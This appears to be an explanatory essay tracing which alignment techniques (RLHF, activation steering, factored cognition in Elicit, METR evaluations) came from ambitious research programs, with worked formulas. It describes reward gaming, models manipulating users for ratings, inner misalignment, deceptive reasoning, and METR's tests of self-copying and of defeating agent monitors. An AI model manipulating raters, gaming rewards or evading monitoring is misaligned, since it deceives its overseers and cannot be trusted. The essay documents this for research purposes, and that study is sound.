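# Techniques from ambitious AI alignment programs that entered ordinary use

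## The ambitious programs and what they set out to do

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that try to do what the people running them want. Since the mid-2010s, a handful of research programs have aimed to solve all or much of that problem for systems more capable than any person. None had succeeded as of October 2026, but AI companies and others have adopted some of the programs' methods for smaller jobs than the inventors had in mind. Judging the programs therefore requires finding out which parts of them are now in ordinary use and whether that use justifies what the programs cost.

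### What alignment means

The definition that best fits these programs comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls a system aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who is trying their hardest, and who may buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges and still count as aligned, because the assistant meant to get what the employer wanted but didn't know what that was. The definition therefore excludes making a system competent, working out what is actually good for the operator, and confining a system that has the wrong aims so securely that it can do no harm. Christiano places the last of these under the wider "control problem".

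He concedes the definition is very imprecise. It isn't clear what "trying" means for an AI system, and spelling out "what the operator wants" is part of the problem.

The research is motivated by worry about the scale of AI use more than about malice in any one machine. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano described a future in which machines do nearly all the important thinking, as if every human had ten bad employees. People might be unable to replace the machines, because nobody else could do the work as cheaply and the machines would by then control the means of replacing them. He guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, a figure that already accounts for the chance that alignment goes well.

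### Models, training and proofs

The AI systems at issue are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand, running the network on examples and repeatedly nudging each weight in the direction that would have made the output a little better. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce essays, computer code or one side of a conversation.

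During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model predicts the next word across a huge body of text, and its errors determine how its weights change. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not necessarily useful. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, because its training text contains both patterns. Later training, often called fine-tuning, shifts the pretrained weights towards behaviour the developers want. Many alignment proposals act at this later stage. For example, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that has already learned next-word prediction and only then applies its alignment method.

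Some later training has the model copy good examples, and some uses a reward, a number that scores the model's output. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward can come from software that checks who won a game, from a person, or from a second network that predicts the score a person would give.

As a network processes an input, each layer computes intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, the activations differ for every input. Anyone with full access to the network can record all of them, but the recording doesn't show what they represent. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

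A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in such small steps and such exact language that a simple program can confirm that each step follows from the ones before. Readers therefore do not need to trust the author. But the proof establishes only the statement proved, so a proof that an autopilot never banks an aircraft beyond 60 degrees does not show that 60 degrees is safe.

### Ambitious and incremental research

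A program counts as ambitious here if it aims to solve alignment, or a large part of it, and has a low chance of fully succeeding. A by-product is a technique that came out of such a program and that people use for a more modest goal than the program's original one.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is an example of the incremental alternative. It lists five practical research problems related to accidents in machine learning, including how to stop a system from causing harmful side effects while it pursues its objective. A team that halves those side effects has achieved a good part of its goal. Ambitious programs, judged by their original aims, often don't allow for such partial success. ARC's theorists, for example, reject a training method as soon as someone can describe one plausible way a network could work inside that would make the method fail,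 however unlikely it is. They would therefore reject a method even if it worked on 99 networks out of 100.

The line separates aims, and some people worked on both sides of it. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Christiano, three of the six people who wrote the 2016 paper, also started or co-wrote the four older programs described below. The topics overlap too. Buhl and colleagues cite the same paper for the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to give accurate feedback to a system when the human judges have limited skill and time. That problem was on a list of practical ones in 2016, and within two years two ambitious programs were devoted to it.

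### Five programs

Much of this work starts from a shortage of good reward signals. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where the training signal could come from. Software can compute it for a game of Go, and a person can supply it for labelling an image or driving well. But nobody can judge well enough how an AI system sets economic policy or designs a transit network, except perhaps by waiting years for the outcome. Developers then tend to use a measurable proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that optimises the proxy hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

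#### Christiano's prosaic program

From 2016 Christiano argued that researchers should try to align "prosaic" AI, meaning systems built with existing machine learning methods and no new insight into the nature of intelligence. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, thought this was probably infeasible and wanted a much deeper theory of intelligence first. Christiano answered that work could start at once, and that if the task was hopeless, the world needed to find out early. The program's basic technique was training on human preferences. A more ambitious technique, iterated amplification, was meant for tasks that no person can judge unaided. Christiano and colleagues wrote that, if all went well, the trained system would approximate an exponentially large team of copies of one human expert, and would have learned the expert's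 goals along with the skill. Christiano's overall goal was less demanding than MIRI's. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI took success to mean a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when humans built them.

#### AI safety via debate

Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to train AI systems by having them argue against each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that honesty would be the best strategy in such a contest, even on questions far beyond the judge's own ability. Full success would let people supervise systems much stronger than themselves, and the paper suggested that debate "could resolve AI alignment without sacrificing model strength". The proposal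 depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues acknowledged that only experiments could settle whether this holds in a given setting.

#### Eliciting latent knowledge

ARC made this problem, ELK for short, the subject of its first technical report in December 2021. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. They wanted a method that works in the worst case, however training shapes the model's internals. They stressed that ELK is narrower than alignment as a whole, and set aside questions such as the complexity of human values and the meaning of "agency". But they believed a solution could complete a plan for fully solving "outer" alignment, which means finding a reward that would be safe for a system to maximise. They also expected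 it to help with "inner" alignment, the problem that a model may behave well in training and pursue something else afterwards. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes ELK as one of two central subproblems in ARC's work, alongside the robustness of alignment.

#### The complete reverse-engineering of neural networks

The ambitious program in what is now called mechanistic interpretability has no single founding document. Olah did much to start it, first with work on image-recognition networks and then, from 2020, with a series of essays on "circuits" written with colleagues at OpenAI. Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse-engineering a network as breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis. The ambitious program aims to do this for the whole of a large model. If it succeeded, a person could use knowledge of the model's mechanisms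 to predict its behaviour on any input, spot dangerous reasoning before it led to action, and edit that reasoning out. Only part of the field's work belongs to this program, since many people in the field have smaller goals, such as improving a particular model.

#### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and co-authors proposed giving advanced AI the kind of assurance that engineers seek for bridges and aircraft. Their scheme has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the AI acts on, a precise specification of which effects on that world are acceptable, and a verifier that supplies a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification. If the program fully succeeded, it would produce a powerful AI system with a quantitative guarantee against the harms its designers had specified. ARIA, a British government research agency, has funded work towards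 this goal. The program is a borderline case under Christiano's definition of alignment, because such a guarantee could hold whatever the system was "trying" to do. This makes it closer to his control problem.

### How likely success looked

Whether the programs had a low chance of full success is a matter of judgment, and not all the founders were pessimistic. In the ELK report, Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent. The 50 percent is the chance that a solution exists at all, so the chance that one small organisation would find it must be lower. AI Impacts records one reason for his optimism: many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible. This inclined him to think that AI safety problems are reasonably likely to be easy,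 although a hundred years is much longer than a grant-funded program can count on.

Later assessments by people inside the programs support the label. Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, wrote the 2025 sketch of debate with Buhl and colleagues. The sketch aims for much less than solving alignment. Its goal is to cap the share of misaligned outputs from a slightly superhuman research assistant, working inside an AI company on tasks where a few errors do little damage. Even for that goal, they did not think anyone could yet make a strong argument. Sharkey and colleagues judged that mechanistic interpretability still has "considerable distance to cover" before it makes satisfactory progress on most of its goals.

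The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is still pursuing its program, which it now describes as theoretical research on formal mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director called the agenda "an ambitious bet" and was excited about its chances.

The ELK report is unusual in that Christiano and colleagues wrote down beforehand what the work would be worth if it fell short. They expected to learn where existing training methods would fail, and therefore what to measure. They also expected to have alternative methods to try when that happened, some of which might combine well with others, and a better idea of how far to trust approaches such as debate. All of these benefits would help later alignment work. The list does not include commercial products or uses outside AI safety, so the original case for the program did not depend on them.

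## How to tell whether a technique came from an ambitious program

Most ambitious programs left nothing like the ELK report's list of expected benefits. Somebody has to work out afterwards whether a program produced a given technique, and it is easy to be too generous. A program's staff write on many topics, their former colleagues start companies, and later authors cite well-known work out of habit. Four steps, applied to every technique in the same way, guard against this:

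1. Look for descent, meaning a documented link from the program to the technique. The link can lie in the inventors' stated motives, the names on the papers, the works they cite or the code they reuse.
2. Look for earlier work outside the program, and for people who hit on the technique independently.
3. Assign a level of adoption, using evidence strong enough for that level.
4. Compare what people now do with the technique with what the program wanted it for.

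The best evidence that a technique came from an ambitious program is the motive its inventors wrote down before the technique became popular. Shared authors and code show that people or tools carried over, but people also change employers and start unrelated work. Citations are the weakest evidence because authors tend to cite famous work, and they leave out ideas they absorbed so long ago that they feel like common knowledge.

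A technique can still count as coming from an ambitious program even if earlier work described it. The program may have reduced the resources an old method needed, or introduced it to people who had never heard of it, and it deserves credit for that contribution.

### Levels of adoption

| Level | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | A paper or public write-up with results | A proposal that nobody has tried |
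| Used inside laboratories | A system card, or staff describing how they applied the technique to their company's own models | A paper by company staff who tested only other people's models |
| Part of shipped products | Product documentation, or a company statement that the released system runs the technique | A product from the people who invented the technique |
| Used outside AI safety | Papers or documentation from people working in the other field | A safety paper suggesting that other fields might benefit |

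A system card is the document an AI company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. A technique can reach one level without first reaching those below it. For example, biologists could take up a method that no AI company ships. A rating also needs a date, because companies drop techniques as well as adopt them.

### By-products and their lookalikes

People often mistake three other things for by-products.

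A planned first step is a technique that a program developed because its later stages needed it, as Christiano's program needed training on human preferences. If the technique works, the plan is on course so far. But the original case for the program may already have included the technique's value, in which case adding it as an unexpected bonus counts it twice. The same technique can still have unplanned uses, which are by-products.

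A rediscovery is an older method that the program's researchers found again, often without knowing about the earlier work. The program deserves credit only for improving the method and for any attention it drew to it.

An organisation can also share people with a program without sharing its ideas. It may hire the program's staff, use its offices and take advice from its founder while working on a different problem. The program may then deserve credit for getting the organisation started, but that credit doesn't extend to the program's research agenda.

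Real cases often mix these, as the following ones do.

### Activation steering and shard theory

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's activations while it runs. The weights stay as they were. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, get the vector from a pair of contrasting prompts. They run the model on "Love" and again on "Hate", record the activations at one layer each time, and subtract. If $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the two recordings and $h$ is what the model computes at that layer for a user's prompt, the steered activations are

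$$h' = h + c\,(h_+ - h_-)$$

where $c$ sets the strength. The model then finishes its computation from $h'$ as usual. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult. The steered one continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

The effect can be strong on simple targets. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a small 2019 model, raised the share of outputs containing wedding-related words from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent. The effect on toxic language was much smaller. The average toxicity score of OPT, an openly available model, fell from 0.134 to 0.112, and its text became noticeably less fluent.

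#### Descent

The method grew out of research on shard theory, a hypothesis about how people and neural networks come to have values. In an interview with Quintin Pope, one of its leading researchers, Filan (2023) contrasted a superhuman AI that ruthlessly pursues a single coherent objective with one that has a jumble of desires that different situations activate. Shard theorists expect something like the jumble. They hoped that understanding how training produces these desires would let developers choose them, which would solve a large part of alignment if it worked.

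Alex Turner and a team of trainees tested these ideas on a network that other researchers had trained to move a mouse through mazes to cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes moved the mouse to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The team ran the network on one maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the activations without cheese from those with it to get a "cheese vector" of 32,768 numbers. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations at every step, the network mostly ignored the cheese. Adding the vector did not make the network seek cheese more, and Turner said he didn't know why.

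Shard theory gave the team a reason to expect success. If a network has several goals and the situation determines which one is active, then the activations encode the active goal, and changing them might switch it. Turner conjectured that such vectors could "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" in language models without retraining. He speculated that developers might even subtract a model's tendency to reason deceptively.

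Five of the seven people who wrote the language-model paper also appear in Turner's maze write-up, as its author or in its acknowledgements. So there is good evidence that the technique came from the program. But the team credited earlier work on a "truth vector" with inspiring them to try the subtraction, and one reader commented that they couldn't see any connection to shard theory beyond the team's name. Shard theory probably gave the team its motive and optimism, while the arithmetic came from elsewhere.

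#### Earlier work and independent origins

Turner and colleagues list a lot of earlier work. In 2013 researchers showed that adding and subtracting word vectors could solve some analogies. By 2016 others could make generated faces smile by moving along a "smile" direction inside an image model. In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues steered a language model by altering its activations using a separate classifier. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues extracted steering vectors from a language model, but had to run a new optimisation to find each one.

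Turner's team replaced the optimisation with two prompts and a subtraction, so each new vector was quick to try and took little compute. Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method in 2023 and used it to make models answer more truthfully. Later that year, Zou and colleagues introduced a wider set of techniques under the name "representation engineering".

Turner's dated forecasts also help to show what he knew and when. He had the cheese vector by January 2023. On 9 March he raised his probability that the method would work in language models from 35 to 65 percent, partly because of new results and partly after "learning about related work in this vein". He therefore seems to have found at least some of the older literature after the maze experiment had worked. Steering is largely a rediscovery, though it also improved on the earlier work.

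#### Adoption and present use

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of examples instead of relying on one pair, and tested the result on Meta's Llama 2 Chat. Turner was a co-author, so it is easy to establish that this method descends from the earlier steering work. Researchers were still refining the method in 2026, for example in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*.

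Steering was less successful inside a laboratory. Turner later worked at Google DeepMind, where his team trained steering vectors for the company's Gemini 1.5 models. On the first version, the vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, by more than 10 percent and mostly preserved the models' other abilities. On the next version, the vectors no longer beat better-written prompts, and the team ended the project. The trial meets the standard for use inside a laboratory, because staff applied steering to their own company's models. It doesn't support a higher level, although the related probes that screen deployed models for misuse have reached one. The team had also gone back to training its vectors, so the trial didn't use the shortcut that Turner and colleagues had contributed.

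Shard theory researchers originally hoped to use steering to choose a model's goals. People have since used it to shift topic, tone and truthfulness scores, so it is a by-product of shard theory as well as a partial rediscovery of earlier work.

### How citations mislead

Someone who traced steering only through its formal papers would get its history wrong. In their introduction, Turner and colleagues justify the method by an "elicitation overhang", meaning that models have abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. The introduction doesn't mention shard theory. They had also dropped the method's first name, "algebraic value editing", partly because it was too theory-laden. Someone who read only the introduction would think steering came from research on improving language models' performance.

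Citations can also suggest influence where there was little. Turner's team cites some older work that Turner seems to have learned about only after the cheese vector existed. The Gemini team cited the ELK report when explaining why it wanted to find out what a model really knows. The citation shows a shared concern, but the vectors didn't come from ARC's theory, so counting citations would wrongly credit ARC with them. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* cites both Turner's and Zou's papers, but the citations don't show which of them its authors learned from, if either.

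Missing citations are harder to interpret. In a comment collected in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, the founder of the research lab Ought said he thought a machine learning method called Selection-Inference resembled Ought's approach. The method builds an answer from small reasoning steps that each make sense locally, but its inventors didn't describe it in Ought's terms. They may have picked up the idea from alignment researchers or arrived at it independently. Only drafts, correspondence or interviews could settle which.

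It helps to read what people wrote during the work, such as project notes, dated forecasts, acknowledgements and job advertisements. These are less polished than papers, and the people who wrote them had less reason to tidy up the history.

### Ought and Elicit

Ought was a non-profit that studied factored cognition, the idea that people can split a hard piece of thinking into small parts and give each part to a separate worker, human or machine, who need not see the whole. Christiano's iterated amplification rests on the same idea. Ought also built Elicit, an AI research assistant for reviewing scientific literature.

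Nearly every kind of evidence suggests that Elicit's design came from Ought's alignment program. Ought's founder stuhlmueller wrote that the lab feared AI systems that could do sophisticated planning but that nobody could direct towards "aligned thinking on vague complicated problems". Ought existed to avoid that outcome. Its staff described Elicit's architecture as an implementation of factored cognition. They expected this design, in which people supervise the steps of the reasoning and not just the result, to be better for alignment in the long run. Ought's *Updates* include a post on why the lab was devoted to supervising process. Ought listed Elicit on its code page next to a debugger for programs made of many language-model calls and a tutorial called the Factored Cognition Primer.

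Ought (2023) announced that it had turned Elicit into an independent public benefit corporation, sold the new company the intellectual property and transferred most of Ought's staff to it. Christiano was one of the three board members who approved the sale.

The search for earlier work limits what Ought can claim. Programmers and managers have long divided large jobs into small ones, and software for searching the scientific literature is much older than Elicit. Ought's narrower contribution was to apply this division to language models, with a specific argument for why it would make their reasoning easier to supervise.

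Rating factored cognition as "part of shipped products" requires evidence that Elicit uses it, not just that Elicit shipped. That evidence is Ought's description of the architecture, which supports the rating for the period before the spin-off. A company can completely rebuild its software in three years, so a rating for 2026 would need current technical documentation.

Comparing use with aim is also harder for Elicit than it was for steering. Ought built Elicit both to be useful immediately and to inform its alignment work. Literature reviews were a planned first step, to be followed by other research tasks and eventually general reasoning. After the spin-off, the company still described its mission in Ought's terms, as scaling up good reasoning "starting with researchers". But Ought expected to do very little itself for the next few years, and said it might resume activities if Elicit returned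 profits to its investors. Unless the company or a revived Ought takes the later steps, the literature review tool is in practice a by-product.

The sale also produced an unusually direct financial return. Elicit raised $9 million from investors, and Ought kept a stake in the company. The board, which had an independent valuation, thought that stake alone made the sale prudent. The return is unrealized until Elicit pays out or Ought sells its stake.

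### METR and the problem of shared people

METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. It began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), while ARC's theorists were working on ELK. According to METR's *Updates*, the project announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and by December it was becoming a separate organisation under its present name. AI companies now rely on it for outside checks. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, finishing in March 2026, and that September METR published a summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

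ARC's evaluation work does not seem to have come from its theoretical program, although ARC housed the project and Beth Barnes, who ran ARC Evals, reported to Christiano. The early ARC Evals home page described the project as "largely siloed from ARC's other work". Its main tests checked whether a model could copy itself to new servers, earn money and keep itself running. These tests don't require a method for getting a model to report what it knows. In a 2023 talk, Barnes made a separate case for evaluations as a promising way to reduce existential risk from AI. Her team hoped that companies would commit to holding back larger models once a test showed that a dangerous threshold was near.

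The team borrowed at least one idea from Christiano's program. In an early job advertisement, it described a plan to let models work "in a factored-cognition style", passing parts of a task to copies of themselves so that staff could see where the models struggled. But this idea concerns how to run a test, not why to run one. There was also relevant work elsewhere. A commenter on the advertisement pointed out that José Hernández-Orallo's group in Valencia was already interested in evaluating AI systems for safety.

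METR therefore fails the test of descent from ARC's theory, however widely companies use its evaluations. ARC as an organisation has a better claim to some credit for METR. ARC housed the project and gave it a senior adviser when it was small, and Christiano's standing as an alignment theorist may have helped the project gain access to models at OpenAI and Anthropic. A donor who supported ARC as a whole can reasonably count some of METR's success as a result of the gift. But that success, including the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR reported raising over six months in 2026, is not evidence that research on ELK was useful.

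## Training models on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers use it for tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't easily demonstrate one or write a rule for scoring it. Christiano needed RLHF as a first step in his alignment program, but AI companies adopted it to make language models follow instructions.

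### How RLHF works

Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and fine-tune it on good answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons between the model's own answers, use the comparisons to train a second network called a reward model, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

#### Collecting comparisons

The language model writes several answers to one prompt, and a paid labeller picks the best or ranks them all. Christiano, Leike and colleagues found that people compared things much more consistently than they scored them, so they asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Ranking several answers at once also takes less reading than comparing them pair by pair. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022),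 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

#### Fitting the reward model

The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, the reward. To learn from comparisons, it needs a rule that turns two rewards into a prediction about which answer a person will choose. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If answers A and B have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

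$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the rewards matters, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly each prediction missed:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

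Suppose the reward model gives A a reward of 2.3 and B a reward of 1.2. The gap is 1.1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1.1})$, or about 0.75. The loss is $-\ln 0.75$, about 0.29, if the labeller chooses A, and $-\ln 0.25$, about 1.39, if the labeller chooses B. Training widens the gap a little in the first case and narrows it in the second, where the adjustment is three times as strong because the prediction was further from the labeller's choice. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the reward model can score answers that nobody has compared.

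The formula simplifies how people behave. It implies that labellers almost never err when one answer is far better, but people make mistakes even on easy choices, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that a labeller responded at random. The formula also gives each answer the same score no matter who is judging, but Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert adds that people's preferences can shift as they label many examples in a row, while training treats each label as independent.

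#### Training the language model

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, and reinforcement learning trains it to raise the reward model's scores. Left to itself, this process would push the model towards any strange text that happened to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

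Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer. $\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over the answers the model in training writes.

Suppose an answer has a reward of 1.1, and the model is now 20 times as likely as the starting model to write it. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 0.8. Each further doubling of the answer's probability adds 0.07 to the penalty.

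The average of this logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for penalising it. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it discourages the model from writing the same answer every time. In some experiments, labellers judged only the style of a passage, so the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

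A reward model can also go out of date, because the language model's answers change during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. Collecting fresh comparisons throughout training reduces this problem, but is slower and more complicated.

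### Where RLHF came from

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, gives the fullest account of how the method developed, tracing his work on it to a post he wrote in 2015. He recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. They therefore had little interest in the harder problem of what to do when people can't evaluate the output at all. Christiano worked on RLHF to remove the practical objection and to get people working on the harder problem. He had iterated amplification in mind, which also learns from expensive feedback, so the simpler method had to work first.

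Christiano joined OpenAI full time in 2017 and considered a version with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make a more convincing demonstration. In mid-2017, Christiano tried the method on a language model with help from his colleague Alec Radford. The result didn't look promising enough to scale up. He still hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He later wrote that both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic.

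Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017, wanting to start with RLHF and then go beyond it using debate. In 2018 he started a larger team to work on language models, and it finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. After a second paper made the method look ready for production, some of the team began applying it to OpenAI's products under Ryan Lowe. Their work became InstructGPT, the models that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. Christiano had left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory.

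Christiano, an inventor of RLHF, wrote this account less than two months after ChatGPT's release, while defending the method against critics who thought it had sped up dangerous AI, but older documents support his recollection. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the original project, presented the method as a step towards safe AI because a slightly wrong hand-written goal could lead to dangerous behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) built a research direction on the method and explained how that direction could solve what it called "the agent alignment problem". In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues still called RLHF an important building block in several proposals to align superhuman systems, and cited the 2018 papers on debate and amplification.

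Arbital's *Efficient feedback* similarly argues that some promising ways to control AI need a great deal of human feedback, and that the expense holds back even the research. One remedy it proposes is to train an evaluator to predict people's ratings and then use it to train the main system, which is the central idea of RLHF.

#### Earlier work

Christiano and colleagues cited ten earlier papers, from 2011 to 2016, on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, and wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and co-authors. Akrour's team had worked on small problems, such as controlling systems with four degrees of freedom, and could assume that the reward was a simple combination of hand-coded features. They also asked people to compare whole attempts at a task instead of short clips. Aaron Wilson and co-authors had used short clips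 in 2012, but with simulated human feedback.

TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, also learned a reward function from a human trainer, but in much simpler settings where a system could learn the desired behaviour relatively quickly. Web search engineers had used the idea of learning scores from people's choices even earlier, when they trained ranking systems on users' clicks.

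The 2017 team claimed only to have made the approach practical for deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. They estimated that a separate reward model cut the human interaction needed roughly a thousandfold. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey of the field, also presented the 2017 work as an extension of earlier preference-based methods.

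Natasha Jaques and co-authors had already penalised drift from a starting model, and Ziegler and colleagues adopted their penalty. Florian Böhm and co-authors trained a summarising system on a reward learned from human ratings at about the same time as the OpenAI team. There is strong evidence that modern RLHF came from Christiano's program, but the program extended an existing method, and other groups were doing similar work on language.

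### What the early experiments found

The early RLHF experiments used models that are now obsolete, but they show why researchers came to trust the method. Christiano and colleagues trained systems on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games without showing them the true reward, such as the game score. Instead, contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the one that showed better behaviour. With 700 comparisons, the systems nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight robotics tasks.

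The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons for each of the seven games. In Q*bert the system never learned to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game were confusing to judge. In the racing game Enduro it did better than the same kind of system trained on the real score. Labellers rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, whereas the score rose only once the system had passed one.

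In the best-known demonstration, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons that a person made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but OpenAI reported that it produced a less elegant backflip. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. This was good evidence that human feedback was cheap enough to train on.

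Training language models on human preferences was harder. Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human comparisons to train a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a chosen style. People preferred its descriptive continuations to the original model's 86 percent of the time. For summaries, the team collected 60,000 comparisons, but the resulting models were what they called "smart copiers", which mostly copied whole sentences from the text. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, though not to the article's first three sentences. The team suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers and labellers agreed on the best of four summaries of Reddit posts only 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance.

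In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) responded by training and monitoring their labellers much more closely. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The team used 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries to train a model with 1.3 billion weights. People preferred its summaries to the original human ones 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the rate was 43 percent. Some of the gain came from longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference rate for the team's best model by about 5 percentage points, to around 65 percent.

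OpenAI applied the same procedure to its customers' requests to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs, using roughly 13,000 prompts for the examples and 33,000 for the rankings. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which was the same size, 85 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. InstructGPT models were no less biased than GPT-3 on standard tests.

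By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, the final RLHF run for the largest model used less than 2 percent of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI could therefore get a large improvement for customers without building a larger model, which helps explain why the method moved into products so easily.

### Choices for a developer in 2026

Developers can now train on preferences without following the InstructGPT procedure. They mainly have to decide whether to fit a separate reward model, who should do the labelling, and whether the task needs preferences at all.

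#### A reward model or direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced in 2023, trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. It relies on a mathematical fact about the RLHF objective. For a given reward and penalty strength, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

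where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. This model takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of answers with high rewards. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. DPO therefore puts the model's own probabilities where the reward model's scores would go:

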